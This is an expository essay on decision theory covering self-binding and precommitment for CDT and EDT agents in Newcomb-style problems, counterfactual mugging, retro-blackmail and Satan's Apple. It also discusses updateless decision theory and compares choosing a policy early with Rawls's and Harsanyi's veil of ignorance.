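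This result assumes that predictors respond to what an agent does and not to how it decides. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor that rewards only agents whose rule is to choose the option that comes first alphabetically. A CDT agent that expected to meet this predictor often enough would have reason to adopt that rule.

### Binding before hearing of the problem

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns about the game only after the predictor has filled the boxes. If a CDT agent waits until then to bind itself, it is too late to affect what the boxes contain. The agent would have to bind itself in advance to take one box in any Newcomb's problem it might face.

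In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz thinks it uncontroversial that you should bind yourself if you know about the game before the prediction, but he doubts that you should bind yourself without knowing what game you will face. In his game Newcomb's Revenge, the boxes look the same as in the original problem, but a demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she found that you would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge because they lose nothing by doing so. Those who had bound themselves to take one box in the original problem get $1,000, and the others get $1,001,000.

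Let r be the probability that the agent will face Newcomb's Revenge and not the original problem. With perfect predictors in both, an agent bound to take one box in the original can expect

(1 − r) × $1,000,000 + r × $1,000,

and an agent disposed to take both can expect

(1 − r) × $1,000 + r × $1,001,000.

Binding is better only if r is below 999/1,999, or just under one half. Without more information about the world, Schwarz sees no reason to think either game is more likely. A reader replied that people constantly offer each other trust or power based on judgements of character, which resembles Newcomb's problem, while games like Newcomb's Revenge are much rarer. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another, so everyday cases of trust may not have the same payoffs.

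The reader's argument seems right about which game is more like ordinary life. But it supports binding only for an agent that already knows something about the world it will act in, and an agent that binds itself earlier will know less about that world.

### Retro-blackmail

In Schwarz's example, a CDT agent that binds itself early may guess wrong about what it will face. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which the agent knows exactly what it faces and still refuses a chance to protect itself.

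The case builds on a simpler threat. A researcher steals the source code of a rich artificial agent that plays the stock market, and can use the code to predict the agent perfectly. The researcher has also written a computer virus that will cause a market crash, costing each of them $150 million, unless the agent wires the researcher $100 million within a day. The cautious researcher will release the virus only if the agent is sure to pay. As in the smaller blackmail case with the $100 demand, a CDT agent pays once the threat is real, and an agent already bound to refuse is never threatened. A CDT agent would therefore pay up to $100 million before the theft to bind itself.

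In retro-blackmail, the researcher has the agent's *original* code, the code it had when it first started running:

1. The researcher obtains the original code.
2. The agent, which knows the whole situation, can install a patch that will make it refuse to pay.
3. The researcher works out from the original code whether the agent will install the patch, and therefore whether it would pay.
4. The researcher releases the virus only if the agent would pay.

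The agent's losses at step 2 look like this to CDT:

| | Researcher foresees the patch | Researcher foresees no patch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent installs the patch | $0 | $150 million |
| Agent declines the patch | $0 | $100 million |

The agent can't change its original code, so CDT treats the forecast as fixed. If the researcher predicts the patch, there will be no virus and the patch will make no difference. If the researcher predicts no patch, the virus will come, and an agent with the patch will lose $50 million more than one that is free to pay. Declining the patch is therefore never worse than accepting it, and is better if the virus comes.

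A CDT agent would even pay to avoid installing the patch. If it assigns probability r to the researcher having predicted that it would not install the patch, installing it has an expected cost of r × $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that r could consistently be 1, depending on how the agent models causation. The agent would then pay $49 million to avoid the patch, because $49 million plus the $100 million ransom is less than $150 million.

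The researcher can work this out from the original code and so releases the virus. An agent that would have installed the patch loses nothing, because the researcher foresees that too. With a perfect predictor, the $150 million loss in the table can never happen, but CDT still considers it because CDT varies the agent's choice while holding the forecast fixed.

Binding itself sooner doesn't help a CDT agent. A patch installed on its first day would still not be part of its original code, so the agent would decline it even before the researcher stole anything. The commitment has to be made before the agent exists, so only its programmers can make it. The replacement that a CDT agent writes for itself has the same weakness, because it also ignores any link between its choices and forecasts made from older code.

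Updateless choice isn't enough on its own either. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an agent that selects the best policy but compares policies only by their causal effects will still pay the retro-blackmailer. To avoid paying, it must also reason that the researcher's model of it is running the same procedure it is, and will therefore reach the same conclusion about the patch.

### Binding after the prediction has been made

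An agent that follows EDT has more time to bind itself. The clearest example is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. The predictor is again right 99 percent of the time.

Suppose the agent sees that both boxes are full. Taking only box B would get it $1,000,000, and taking both would get it $1,001,000. Its choice is no longer evidence about whether the million is there, so an EDT agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. The predictor foresees this and usually leaves box B empty.

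Now suppose the predictor has filled the boxes and left, but the agent still has its eyes shut. An EDT agent that expects to take both boxes once it looks can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. If it binds itself to leave box A behind whatever it sees, its binding is evidence that the predictor foresaw it doing so, and it can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The agent would therefore pay up to $979,000 to bind itself at this point, even though the contents of the boxes are already settled. (This assumes that the predictor's forecast takes into account whether the agent will bind itself at the last minute.)

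A CDT agent in the same position could only lose by binding itself, because it would give up $1,000 if box B turned out to be full. To benefit, it would have needed to bind itself before the predictor gathered its information.

An EDT agent could get much the same result by wearing a blindfold. If it can't see into box B, it faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem and takes only that box. Everitt and colleagues find that an EDT agent turns down a free look into the opaque box, whether it treats only its next act or its whole future policy as evidence. A CDT agent doesn't mind looking, since it will take both boxes either way.

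The coin game works the same way. Suppose the predictor has tossed the coin, made its forecast and sealed any prize in an envelope, but the agent hasn't yet seen how the coin landed. A commitment to pay after Heads is still worth $450 to an EDT agent, because it is evidence that the envelope is full if the coin landed Tails. To a CDT agent it is worth −$50, because it brings a one-half chance of losing $100 and no offsetting gain.

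Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the transparent version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which an agent is dying in the desert. A driver who can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy will take the agent to the city if she believes it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Being left to die would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent sees any reason to pay, so the driver leaves such an agent behind 99 times out of 100, for an expected loss of $990,000. An agent that has bound itself to pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. A CDT agent has to bind itself before the driver decides. An EDT agent could in principle do it later, as long as it doesn't yet know her decision.

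EDT also reverses the result in retro-blackmail. Until the agent learns whether the virus is out, installing the patch is evidence that the researcher foresaw the patch and did not release the virus. An EDT agent would therefore pay up to $100 million for the patch, whereas a CDT agent might pay $49 million to avoid it.

### Evidential blackmail

EDT can also create a need for binding where CDT has none. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, an agent thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance that a scandal will force out the head of a company it has invested in, which would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there will be a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher sends the agent a letter asking for $100 million if exactly one of the following is true:

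- There is no scandal, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter.
- There is a scandal, and the agent will refuse on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule but doesn't reveal which of the two is true.

Once the letter has arrived, an EDT agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. A CDT agent refuses because it sees that paying does nothing to prevent a scandal.

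Before any letter arrives, the agent can compare the two policies:

- If it will refuse, it gets the letter only when there is a scandal. Its expected loss is 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million.
- If it will pay, it gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6 percent of the time. Its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million from paying the researcher, plus the same $0.6 million from the scandal, which makes $100.2 million.

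Neither policy affects the chance of a scandal. Before reading the letter, an EDT agent agrees, and it would pay up to $99.6 million to bind itself to refuse. After reading the letter, it would pay almost $50 million to avoid being bound, because it now takes refusal as proof of the scandal.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same scheme with a rumour of termites and a letter demanding $1,000. They add that better self-knowledge doesn't protect an EDT agent, since it pays even if it already knows it will pay. The agent has to bind itself before it sees the letter.

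### The deadlines compared

Each entry below gives the last moment an agent still wants to bind itself, assuming the other party's forecast accounts for any binding the agent will do. There is a separate dispute about whether a theory that sets such deadlines is mistaken for that reason.

| Problem | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy | Just before the copying | No need, since it cooperates anyway |
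| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | Just before the predictor gathers its information | No need, since it takes one box anyway |
| Newcomb's problem, transparent boxes | Just before the predictor gathers its information | Just before it sees what is in the boxes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Just before the driver makes up her mind | Just before it learns what she has decided |
| Coin game | Just before the predictor gathers its information or the agent sees the coin, whichever is first | Just before it sees the coin |
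| Blackmail using the agent's current code | Just before the researcher takes the code | Just before it learns whether the virus is out |
| Retro-blackmail | Never, since the deadline falls before the agent exists | Just before it learns whether the virus is out |
| Evidential blackmail | No need, since it refuses anyway | Just before it sees the letter |

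## Does wanting to bind yourself show that your way of deciding is mistaken?

An agent that follows CDT or EDT will buy a contract that forces it to pay after Heads. Without the contract, it would later apply the same theory correctly and refuse to pay. Some decision theorists conclude that the theory must be wrong. Others think the theory is sound and that agents that can't bind themselves simply do worse in some situations.

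### The argument from hypothetical commitment

The case against the theory has three premises:

1. According to the agent's decision theory, it should bind itself before the toss to pay after Heads.
2. Between then and the moment of choice, nothing changes except the agent's information.
3. If only its information will change, a sound theory never implies that an agent should pay to stop itself from following the theory later.

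If all three are true, the agent's theory is unsound. The usual remedy is a theory on which the agent should pay after Heads whether or not it bound itself. The agent then acts on a commitment it would have made, even if it never did. That would settle Nesov's original problem, in which the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed.

Soares and Fallenstein accept that wanting to bind yourself shows that your way of deciding is mistaken, because the best policy, judged by the agent's prior, is never worse than updating first and then choosing an act.

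The first premise is true of the coin game if the agent hears about it early enough, but it isn't true of every theory in every problem. A CDT agent never wants the patch in retro-blackmail. Meacham gives a simpler example, a Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born. A CDT agent never wants to bind itself to take one box in that problem. So the argument can't show that CDT fails by its own standard there, and anyone who thinks the agent should take one box needs a different reason.

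A defender of CDT can also argue that the agent's abilities change along with its information. Before the toss, signing the contract would cause the predictor to forecast a payment. Once the coin has landed Heads, nothing the agent does can affect the forecast. Similarly, someone who would post a birthday card on Monday, but not on Thursday when the birthday is over, isn't being inconsistent.

Defenders of EDT can't use this defence, because an EDT agent would still sign after the forecast and would change its mind only when it sees the coin. They therefore have to reject the third premise and say that a sound theory can give an agent reason to bind itself against doing what the theory later recommends.

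### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) take this view in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. They present six puzzles about decisions involving infinities, the best known of which is now Satan's Apple.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. He offers Eve the first piece, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and keeps halving the wait, so he has offered her every piece within a minute. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden, which is worth −10. If she takes only finitely many, she can stay.

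Whatever Eve does with the other pieces, taking any one piece doesn't change whether she takes infinitely many, so it doesn't change whether she is expelled. She is therefore better off taking it. The same is true of every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 by refusing everything, and almost 1 by stopping after the hundredth piece. CDT and EDT agree here because, by assumption, her choice about one piece neither affects her other choices nor gives her evidence about them.

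If Eve could bind herself at the start, she could commit to taking 100 pieces and no more. (No number is best, since one more piece always adds a little. Meacham deals with this by letting an agent choose any option that comes close enough to the upper limit.)

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve's theory is not at fault. They write that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind." *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a later paper on the same puzzle, compares Eve to someone with intransitive preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader can take all of such a person's money by selling her one swap after another. Eve can be exploited in the same way, although her preferences have no obvious defect.

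Eve learns nothing during that minute that she didn't foresee, and her wants don't change. She needs to bind herself only because she has to decide about the pieces one at a time. If her theory is blameless, wanting to bind oneself is not in itself a sign of a mistaken theory, and the third premise needs further support.

### What this defence would excuse elsewhere

Meacham calls the defence the Binding Principle, which holds that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if the result arises only for agents that can't bind themselves. (The principle needs an exception for rules that mention binding. Otherwise, no counterintuitive result would count against a rule of maximising expected utility if you can bind yourself and minimising it if you can't.) Meacham then works out what else the principle would excuse.

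An old argument for EDT is that its followers end up richer than CDT's in Newcomb's problem. EDT agents take one box and usually get $1,000,000, while CDT agents take both and usually get $1,000. Defenders of CDT have replied with problems in which EDT agents do badly too. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper used the version with transparent boxes, in which followers of both theories take both boxes and usually get only $1,000.

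In an example from Arntzenius, the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90 percent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win the bet. If you are going to win, a bet on the Red Sox pays more, and if you are going to lose, it costs less. An EDT agent therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game, or $7 over the series. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and wins an average of $7 over the series.

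Under the Binding Principle, neither example counts against EDT, because an EDT agent that could bind itself would do so before looking into the boxes or listening to the predictor. This defense is not available for CDT when the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born. A principle meant to protect standard decision theory in general would therefore strengthen the case for EDT against CDT.

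The principle also excuses CDT in another case. A man knows that Death has predicted whether he will be in Aleppo or Damascus tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. Whichever city he leans towards, he has reason to prefer the other. In Reed Richter's version, the man is in the desert, an hour's walk from each city, with five hours left until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. If he follows CDT, he walks towards one city until he starts to expect Death there, then turns round and walks towards the other until he expects Death there instead. He goes back and forth like this for four hours, hot and thirsty. Because he can foresee this, he would bind himself at the start to go straight to one city if he could.

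Meacham thinks that wasting those four hours counts against CDT, even if the man would have bound himself given the chance. Adding the option to bind himself changes the problem, and a good result in the new problem doesn't excuse a bad result in the old one. Meacham objects in the same way to defending CDT by giving the man a coin whose outcome Death can't predict. Such a coin would be useful, as omniscience would be, but a theory still has to give good advice to people who have neither.

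He does accept a weaker principle. If agents that can't bind themselves get some bad result under every decision theory, then that result isn't a fault in any particular theory. But this principle doesn't help CDT or EDT, because some other theories would have Eve stop in time.

Schwarz has more sympathy for Arntzenius and colleagues, and is inclined to agree with them that an ideally rational agent needs the ability to bind itself. Unlike Meacham, he thinks it also needs the ability to randomise. On his account, an agent that has bound itself to take one box later carries out its plan blindly, without deciding anything. A rational agent can therefore end up taking one box, although no agent can rationally decide to.

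### Theories that recommend themselves

Skyrms observed that choosing a decision theory to use on a series of problems is itself a decision problem, so one can apply a decision theory to that choice. A theory is *self-recommending* if adopting it is among the choices it permits. In Meacham's more exact definition, given certain probabilities and utilities, a theory recommends itself if the policies its followers would carry out are among those it ranks highest.

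No theory should pass this test from every standpoint, and Meacham sets aside three kinds of agent:

- An agent that knows a coin landed Heads, but will have forgotten by the time it can bet, would rather have a rule of always betting on Heads. The trouble lies in its memory.
- An agent that cares about the happiness of all sentient beings, but expects to care only about money later, would rather not leave its later self free to choose.
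- An alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar without drinking, but expects to give in and drink, ranks "go and don't drink" above staying at home, although her theory correctly tells her to stay at home.

Like the premise that only information changes, these exclusions leave only agents that update correctly, keep their utilities and expect to follow their theory. Even for these agents, EDT fails to recommend itself in the transparent Newcomb's problem, and CDT fails to do so in Satan's Apple. Meacham takes this as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to look for a better theory.

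A theory can pass the test and still be terrible. One example is the rule of always choosing the act with the *lowest* expected utility. In ordinary problems without predictors, someone who follows this rule after each observation carries out the policy with the lowest expected utility overall, which is also the policy that ranks highest under the rule.

A decision theory can recommend switching to another theory without being wrong. A predictor could set out to ruin anyone who follows a particular theory, which would then recommend switching, and this could happen to any theory. Whether it counts against a theory depends on why the theory's followers do badly.

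### Making oneself irrational

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent in the desert has good reason to make itself into one that will pay the driver her $1,000. Derek Parfit, the philosopher the case is named after, held that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. On that view, it was worth becoming an agent that would pay, but paying is still irrational once the hitchhiker is safely in the city, because it gets nothing for its $1,000.

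If this is right, the third premise fails. An agent can have good reason to adopt almost any belief or disposition if someone offers enough for it. Suppose a millionaire with a reliable brain scanner will give $1,000,000 to anyone who believes that 7 is an even number, and you have a pill that would produce the belief. You might well take the pill, but 7 would still be odd. In the same way, a predictor can make it profitable to become an agent that pays after Heads without making the payment itself rational.

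Gibbard and Harper answered the taunt about riches by saying that if a predictor richly rewards irrational behaviour, irrational people will get rich. Meacham doesn't find this very satisfying. It shows that CDT is consistent, but a follower of EDT will answer that an act that reliably brings a reward in advance is rational for that reason.

The issue is sharpest when one option in the later choice is far better than the other. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, an agent considers what would follow from each answer its decision procedure might give. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines a blackmailer who knows a secret that would ruin you and will keep quiet if you pay him $1. You are certain never to face anything similar again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and normally leaves everyone else alone. Under this theory, you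 should refuse, because agents that refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

Refusing looks less strange once we work out how accurate the blackmailer must be for it to be the better policy. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and he misjudges refusers and payers alike with probability e. A refuser's expected loss is then e × $1,000,000, and a payer's is (1 − e) × $1. Refusing is better only if e is below 1 in 1,000,001, so an agent that follows the best policy will pay any blackmailer less reliable than that. If he is that reliable, refusers almost never find themselves in Schwarz's example. But the rare one who does will be ruined for the sake of a dollar, and won't benefit from the policy's lower expected loss.

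Schwarz also disputes that agents who refuse the second box do better. Once you are looking at the two transparent boxes, taking both gets you $1,000 more, whatever you see. Agents who refuse do better only if one also counts the situations that their disposition gets them into. He accepts that this matters to an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime, but says the engineer can get the same behaviour another way.

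His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between a woman and her clone. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison, and if both confess, each gets five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish CDT agent confesses. But suppose she cares as much about her clone's years in prison as about her own. If the clone stays silent, their total is 2 years if she stays silent and 10 if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is 10 either way. Silence is then never worse, so she can stay silent without giving up CDT. This answers the engineer's question by changing what the agent wants, so it doesn't help a selfish agent decide what to do given what it already wants.

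Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement about the $1 blackmail from neutral premises. He thinks he and his opponents have simply reached opposite verdicts on the same case.

### Which problems are fair

Defenders of updateless choice reply that the pill is a bad comparison. The millionaire pays for a belief, and no behavior will earn the money without it. The driver in the desert doesn't care how the hitchhiker thinks, only whether she will be paid. She would give a lift to an agent with a contract, one that keeps its promises out of habit, or one that loves giving money away.

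Schwarz quotes a test that Yudkowsky and Soares base on this difference. A decision problem is *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that problem. An agent that ends up poor in a fair problem can't complain that the problem discriminates against its theory, because it would have done as well as anyone else if it had been disposed to act as they do.

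Schwarz doubts that the test is neutral, because it leaves open what "depends" means. If one thing depends on another whenever the second is evidence for the first, EDT will often do best. A defender of CDT will say that even the standard Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, and the agent can't control that. Schwarz can find a reading of "depends" on which functional decision theory does better in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is made to suit the theory.

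He also thinks Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon rewards agents that would take both boxes in the original problem, is no more unfair than the original. The obvious objection is that the demon rewards behaviour in a different problem, but the coin game also rewards the agent after Tails for what it would have done after Heads. Anyone who makes this objection and still calls the coin game fair has to treat Heads and Tails as two parts of one problem, and can then treat Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge in the same way.

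An updateless agent would choose one policy to cover both the original problem and the Revenge. It would take one box in the original only if it thought the Revenge was less likely. Schwarz's example therefore counts against a fixed habit of taking one box, but not against following the policy that is best according to one's prior. It does show that the best policy then depends heavily on the choice of prior.

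The fairness test handles the pill case by giving a principled reason to ignore people who pay others to hold strange beliefs, but it doesn't show that the hitchhiker acts rationally in paying the driver. A defender of CDT can agree that the driver rewards only behaviour and still call that behaviour irrational.

### Acting on a plan you never made

Someone who accepts the third premise still has to say what an agent should do instead. The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have defended keeping to one's plans, as the resolute chooser does. According to Meacham, their rules would require Eve to stop at the hundredth piece if she had planned to. But these rules apply only to an agent who has actually made a plan or commitment, and the agent in Nesov's original problem hasn't.

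Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* does without the plan. It tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do if it had been able to. Let c₀ and u₀ be the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. The value of a strategy s is

Σ over w of c₀(w : s) × u₀(w),

where w ranges over possible worlds and c₀(w : s) is the initial probability of w if the agent follows s. To get an evidential version, read this as a conditional probability. For a causal version, count only what following s would bring about. The agent then performs whatever act the best strategy prescribes in its present situation. If its initial probabilities gave Heads and Tails equal chances, paying after Heads has a value of $450 on the evidential version, so it pays.

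People have asked Meacham why an agent should care what seemed reasonable by its initial probabilities when it has better ones now. He replies that the objection is circular. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current probabilities, cohesive decision theory is wrong by definition. Otherwise, one has to judge the theory by its verdicts in particular cases. He thinks its verdicts compare well with those of CDT and EDT, but the $1 blackmail case shows that not everyone will agree.

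He also admits that the theory has some unwelcome implications. Under it, the alcoholic should go to the bar, because her best strategy is to go and not drink. The chance that she won't follow that strategy is ignored. In Satan's Apple, Eve is permitted but not required to stop in time, so the theory is weaker there than the rules of Gauthier and McClennen.

### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) reached a similar rule by asking how to write the decision procedure of an AI that knows its own source code. The procedure takes all the AI's memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. Dai represents the world as a program that calls this procedure at certain points. The AI considers each possible output, estimates how the program would run if the procedure returned it, and picks the one that leads to the best result.

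In Dai's version of the coin game, the AI starts with $100 and the prize is $10,000. The world program runs once with Heads and once with Tails, and the two runs count equally. In the Tails run, the predictor works out what the AI's procedure returns for the input "Heads". If the predictor is perfect, an AI that pays finishes with $0 in the Heads run and $10,100 in the Tails run, for an average of $5,050. An AI that refuses finishes with $100 in both, so Dai's AI pays.

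The AI never lowers the probability of the Tails run to zero, even when its input is "Heads", which is why Dai and others call the theory *updateless*. It can ignore a run only if its output makes no difference in that run.

An updateless AI can still learn from experience. Dai imagines an urn with five red balls and five white ones, drawn without replacement. Before each draw, the AI states the probability of red, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the color drawn. Its best first output is 5/10. If the first ball is red, its best second output is 4/9, the same as if it had updated in the ordinary way.

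LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the theory's aim as acting as if one had made every commitment one would have wanted to make, without having to think of them all beforehand. In one example, Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her. Carrying out the threat after a theft would only add to her loss, so the threat is irrational under standard game theory. Alice should carry it out under updateless decision theory, provided people like Bob seldom steal from people like her.

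### Single acts and whole policies

In Dai's first version, now known as UDT 1.0, the AI chooses an output only for the input it has received. Dai later found that such an AI can fail to coordinate with itself, and revised the theory so that the AI chooses a whole policy. The revised version is known as UDT 1.1.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the two side by side. Let E be a possible way for all the relevant programs to run, and U(E) its utility. After receiving input X, UDT 1.0 gives each output Y the value

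Σ over E of M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E if the AI returned Y for X. UDT 1.1 instead gives a value to each function f from inputs to outputs:

Σ over E of M(f, E) × U(E).

It finds the best function, f*, without looking at its input, and then returns f*(X).

An example on LessWrong illustrates the difference. An agent sees how a coin landed, then chooses between $10 and $20. It gets the sum it chooses only if it would have chosen the same sum had the coin landed the other way. Otherwise it gets nothing. It should choose $20 however the coin lands.

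Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent sees Heads, thinks it would have chosen $20 after Tails with probability p, and doesn't treat its present choice as evidence about the other one. Choosing $20 is worth p × $20 and choosing $10 is worth (1 − p) × $10, so it chooses $20 only if p is above one third. An agent that starts out expecting to choose $10 will choose $10 whichever side it sees, which confirms its expectation. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four possible policies, which are worth $20, $10, $0 and $0, and picks the one worth $20.

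Having a UDT 1.0 agent assume that it would make the same choice after either side of the coin works here, but fails if the two choices have to differ. Suppose the agent sees the coin and then presses a red or green button, and it wins $100 only if it would have pressed the other button had the coin landed the other way. If it assumes that it would press the same button both times, both buttons look worthless. If it instead assumes that it would press red after the other result, it will press green whichever way the coin lands, and win nothing. A UDT 1.1 agent sees that the plan "red after Heads, green after Tails" is worth $100, and so is the reverse. It chooses one of them before taking the coin into account, so it wins whichever way the coin lands.

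Both versions rely on M, which Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", to estimate what would follow if the AI's own procedure returned something it may never return. Dai left open how M should do this, and Soares and Fallenstein found no fully satisfactory answer. They separate the theory's idea of choosing policies instead of acts from its idea of treating a choice as settling the output of every copy of the same procedure, wherever and whenever it runs.

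The argument from hypothetical commitment supports choosing policies, but it gives much less support to the idea about copies. In an example from Schwarz, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory, as he does. If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under the theory, he should have children. The argument from hypothetical commitment can't support this conclusion, because no commitment of his could have brought about his own birth.

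### Updateless choice as a theory of commitment

One proposal would end the dispute by treating updateless theories as theories of commitment rather than rivals to CDT. Everyone agrees that an agent should bind itself before the predictor makes its forecast, if it can. So an agent might resolve, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to bind itself to do beforehand. CDT would remain the correct account of which acts are rational, and a rule like Dai's would describe what the resolution requires. The hitchhiker could then admit in the city that paying is irrational, but pay anyway because it has made itself an agent that pays.

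Schwarz reports that when he taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of those who favoured taking one box were followers of evidential decision theory (EDT). Many came to agree that their reasoning also favoured taking one box when both boxes are transparent, although under EDT one should then take both. They argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the predictor puts in the million. This is a reason to make the commitment, but not directly a reason to choose the act.

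But the proposal still leaves CDT and updateless decision theory in disagreement about an agent that has never made the resolution and learns about the coin game only when it sees Heads. CDT gives this agent a reason to make the resolution for future games, but no reason to let it cover this one, since that would cost $100 and bring nothing. According to updateless decision theory, the agent should pay now.

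They also disagree about forecasts based on what the agent was like before it made the resolution. This hardly matters for people, because nobody has predicted them closely enough to distinguish someone who will make such a resolution from someone who already chooses updatelessly. It matters more for a program if someone has kept its original code, as in retro-blackmail.

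## How is binding early like choosing behind a veil of ignorance?

Two farmers who agree in spring to share their harvests can find terms that suit both, because neither knows whose field the hail will hit. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls each based a theory of justice on this kind of ignorance, asking what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it. An agent that picks a policy before making an observation is in a similar position, because it doesn't know which of its possible later selves it will become.

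### Two veils

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls uses the term "original position" for the imaginary situation in which people choose these rules. They are rational and look after their own interests, but they choose behind a "veil of ignorance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they don't know their personal characteristics, their ideas of a good life, or their social and historical circumstances. They do know general facts about psychology, economics and other sciences. Nobody can insist on rules that favour the rich, for example, because nobody knows whether they are rich. Rawls counts institutions as just if they follow the principles people would agree on there.

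Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, points out that he had used the same idea in the 1950s, before Rawls did. The two disagree about how people behind the veil should choose. Harsanyi's chooser assumes an equal chance of being each of the n members of society and maximises expected utility. If a set of rules would give the members utilities u₁ to uₙ, its value to the chooser is

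(1/n) × Σ over i of uᵢ,

which is the average utility in that society. So a selfish person behind this veil picks the same rules as a utilitarian who wants the highest average.

Rawls thinks people behind the veil have no basis for assigning such probabilities. He has them follow the *maximin* rule, under which they choose the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Each person then judges a society by how well its worst-off member does.

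Harsanyi objects that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Suppose you live in New York and must choose between a dull job there and an excellent one in Chicago, but taking the Chicago job means flying tomorrow. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so under maximin you must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is. If dying has a utility of 0, the dull job 0.9 and the excellent job 1, an expected-utility maximiser takes the flight whenever the chance of a crash is below 10 percent.

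He makes the same objection to maximin as a rule for society. A doctor has enough of an antibiotic to treat one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. Under Rawls's principle, the doctor should treat the cancer patient, who is worse off. Someone with an even chance of being either patient would maximise expected utility by having the doctor treat the otherwise healthy one.

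### The coin game behind each veil

In counterfactual mugging, the agent has two possible selves, one that sees Heads and one that sees Tails. Their results in dollars are as follows.

| Policy | After Heads | After Tails | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$100 | $1,000 | $450 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent pays if it averages in Harsanyi's way and refuses if it uses maximin. The maximin agent would still refuse if the prize were raised to a billion dollars or the chance of Heads were cut to one in a million.

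When the agent's policy doesn't affect what it will observe, the expected utility of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ over o of P(o) × u(o, π),

where u(o, π) is the utility the agent ends up with if it has policy π and observes o. This is Harsanyi's sum with possible selves in place of people and the agent's own probabilities in place of 1/n. Demski and colleagues make the same comparison when they describe updateless choice as utilitarian welfare maximisation applied to one's possible selves.

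An agent that averages over outcomes can still be careful with money. Suppose its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, so each doubling is worth the same to it. If it has w dollars, it should pay only if (w − 100) × (w + 1,000) > w², so w must be above about $111. An agent with only $105 should refuse, because it would have $5 left after Heads.

Maximin also doesn't always lead to refusal. Rawls's principle concerns how well off people end up, not how much they gain or lose. Suppose another bet will leave the agent with $5,000 if the coin lands Heads but only $100 if it lands Tails. If the agent refuses to pay, its worst result is $100. If it pays, it will have $4,900 after Heads and $1,100 after Tails, so its worst result is $1,100 and it should pay under maximin. The farmers' bargain is similar, since the lucky farmer gives to the unlucky one. Averaging and maximin conflict in the original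 coin game because the agent has to pay in the branch where it is already worse off.

### Where the likeness ends

People who use Rawls's veil to think about justice already know who they are and have to set that knowledge aside. But an agent that hears of the coin game before the toss really doesn't know how the coin will land, and it can sign a contract that will still bind it after it finds out.

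Ignorance also doesn't make the binder fair to others. Rawls's people are self-interested too, but each might turn out to be anyone, so each has a selfish reason to care how everyone fares. The binder can only turn out to be some version of itself, so its ignorance gives it no such reason. Similarly, two burglars who agree in advance to share whatever either steals treat each other fairly, but their agreement does nothing for their victims.

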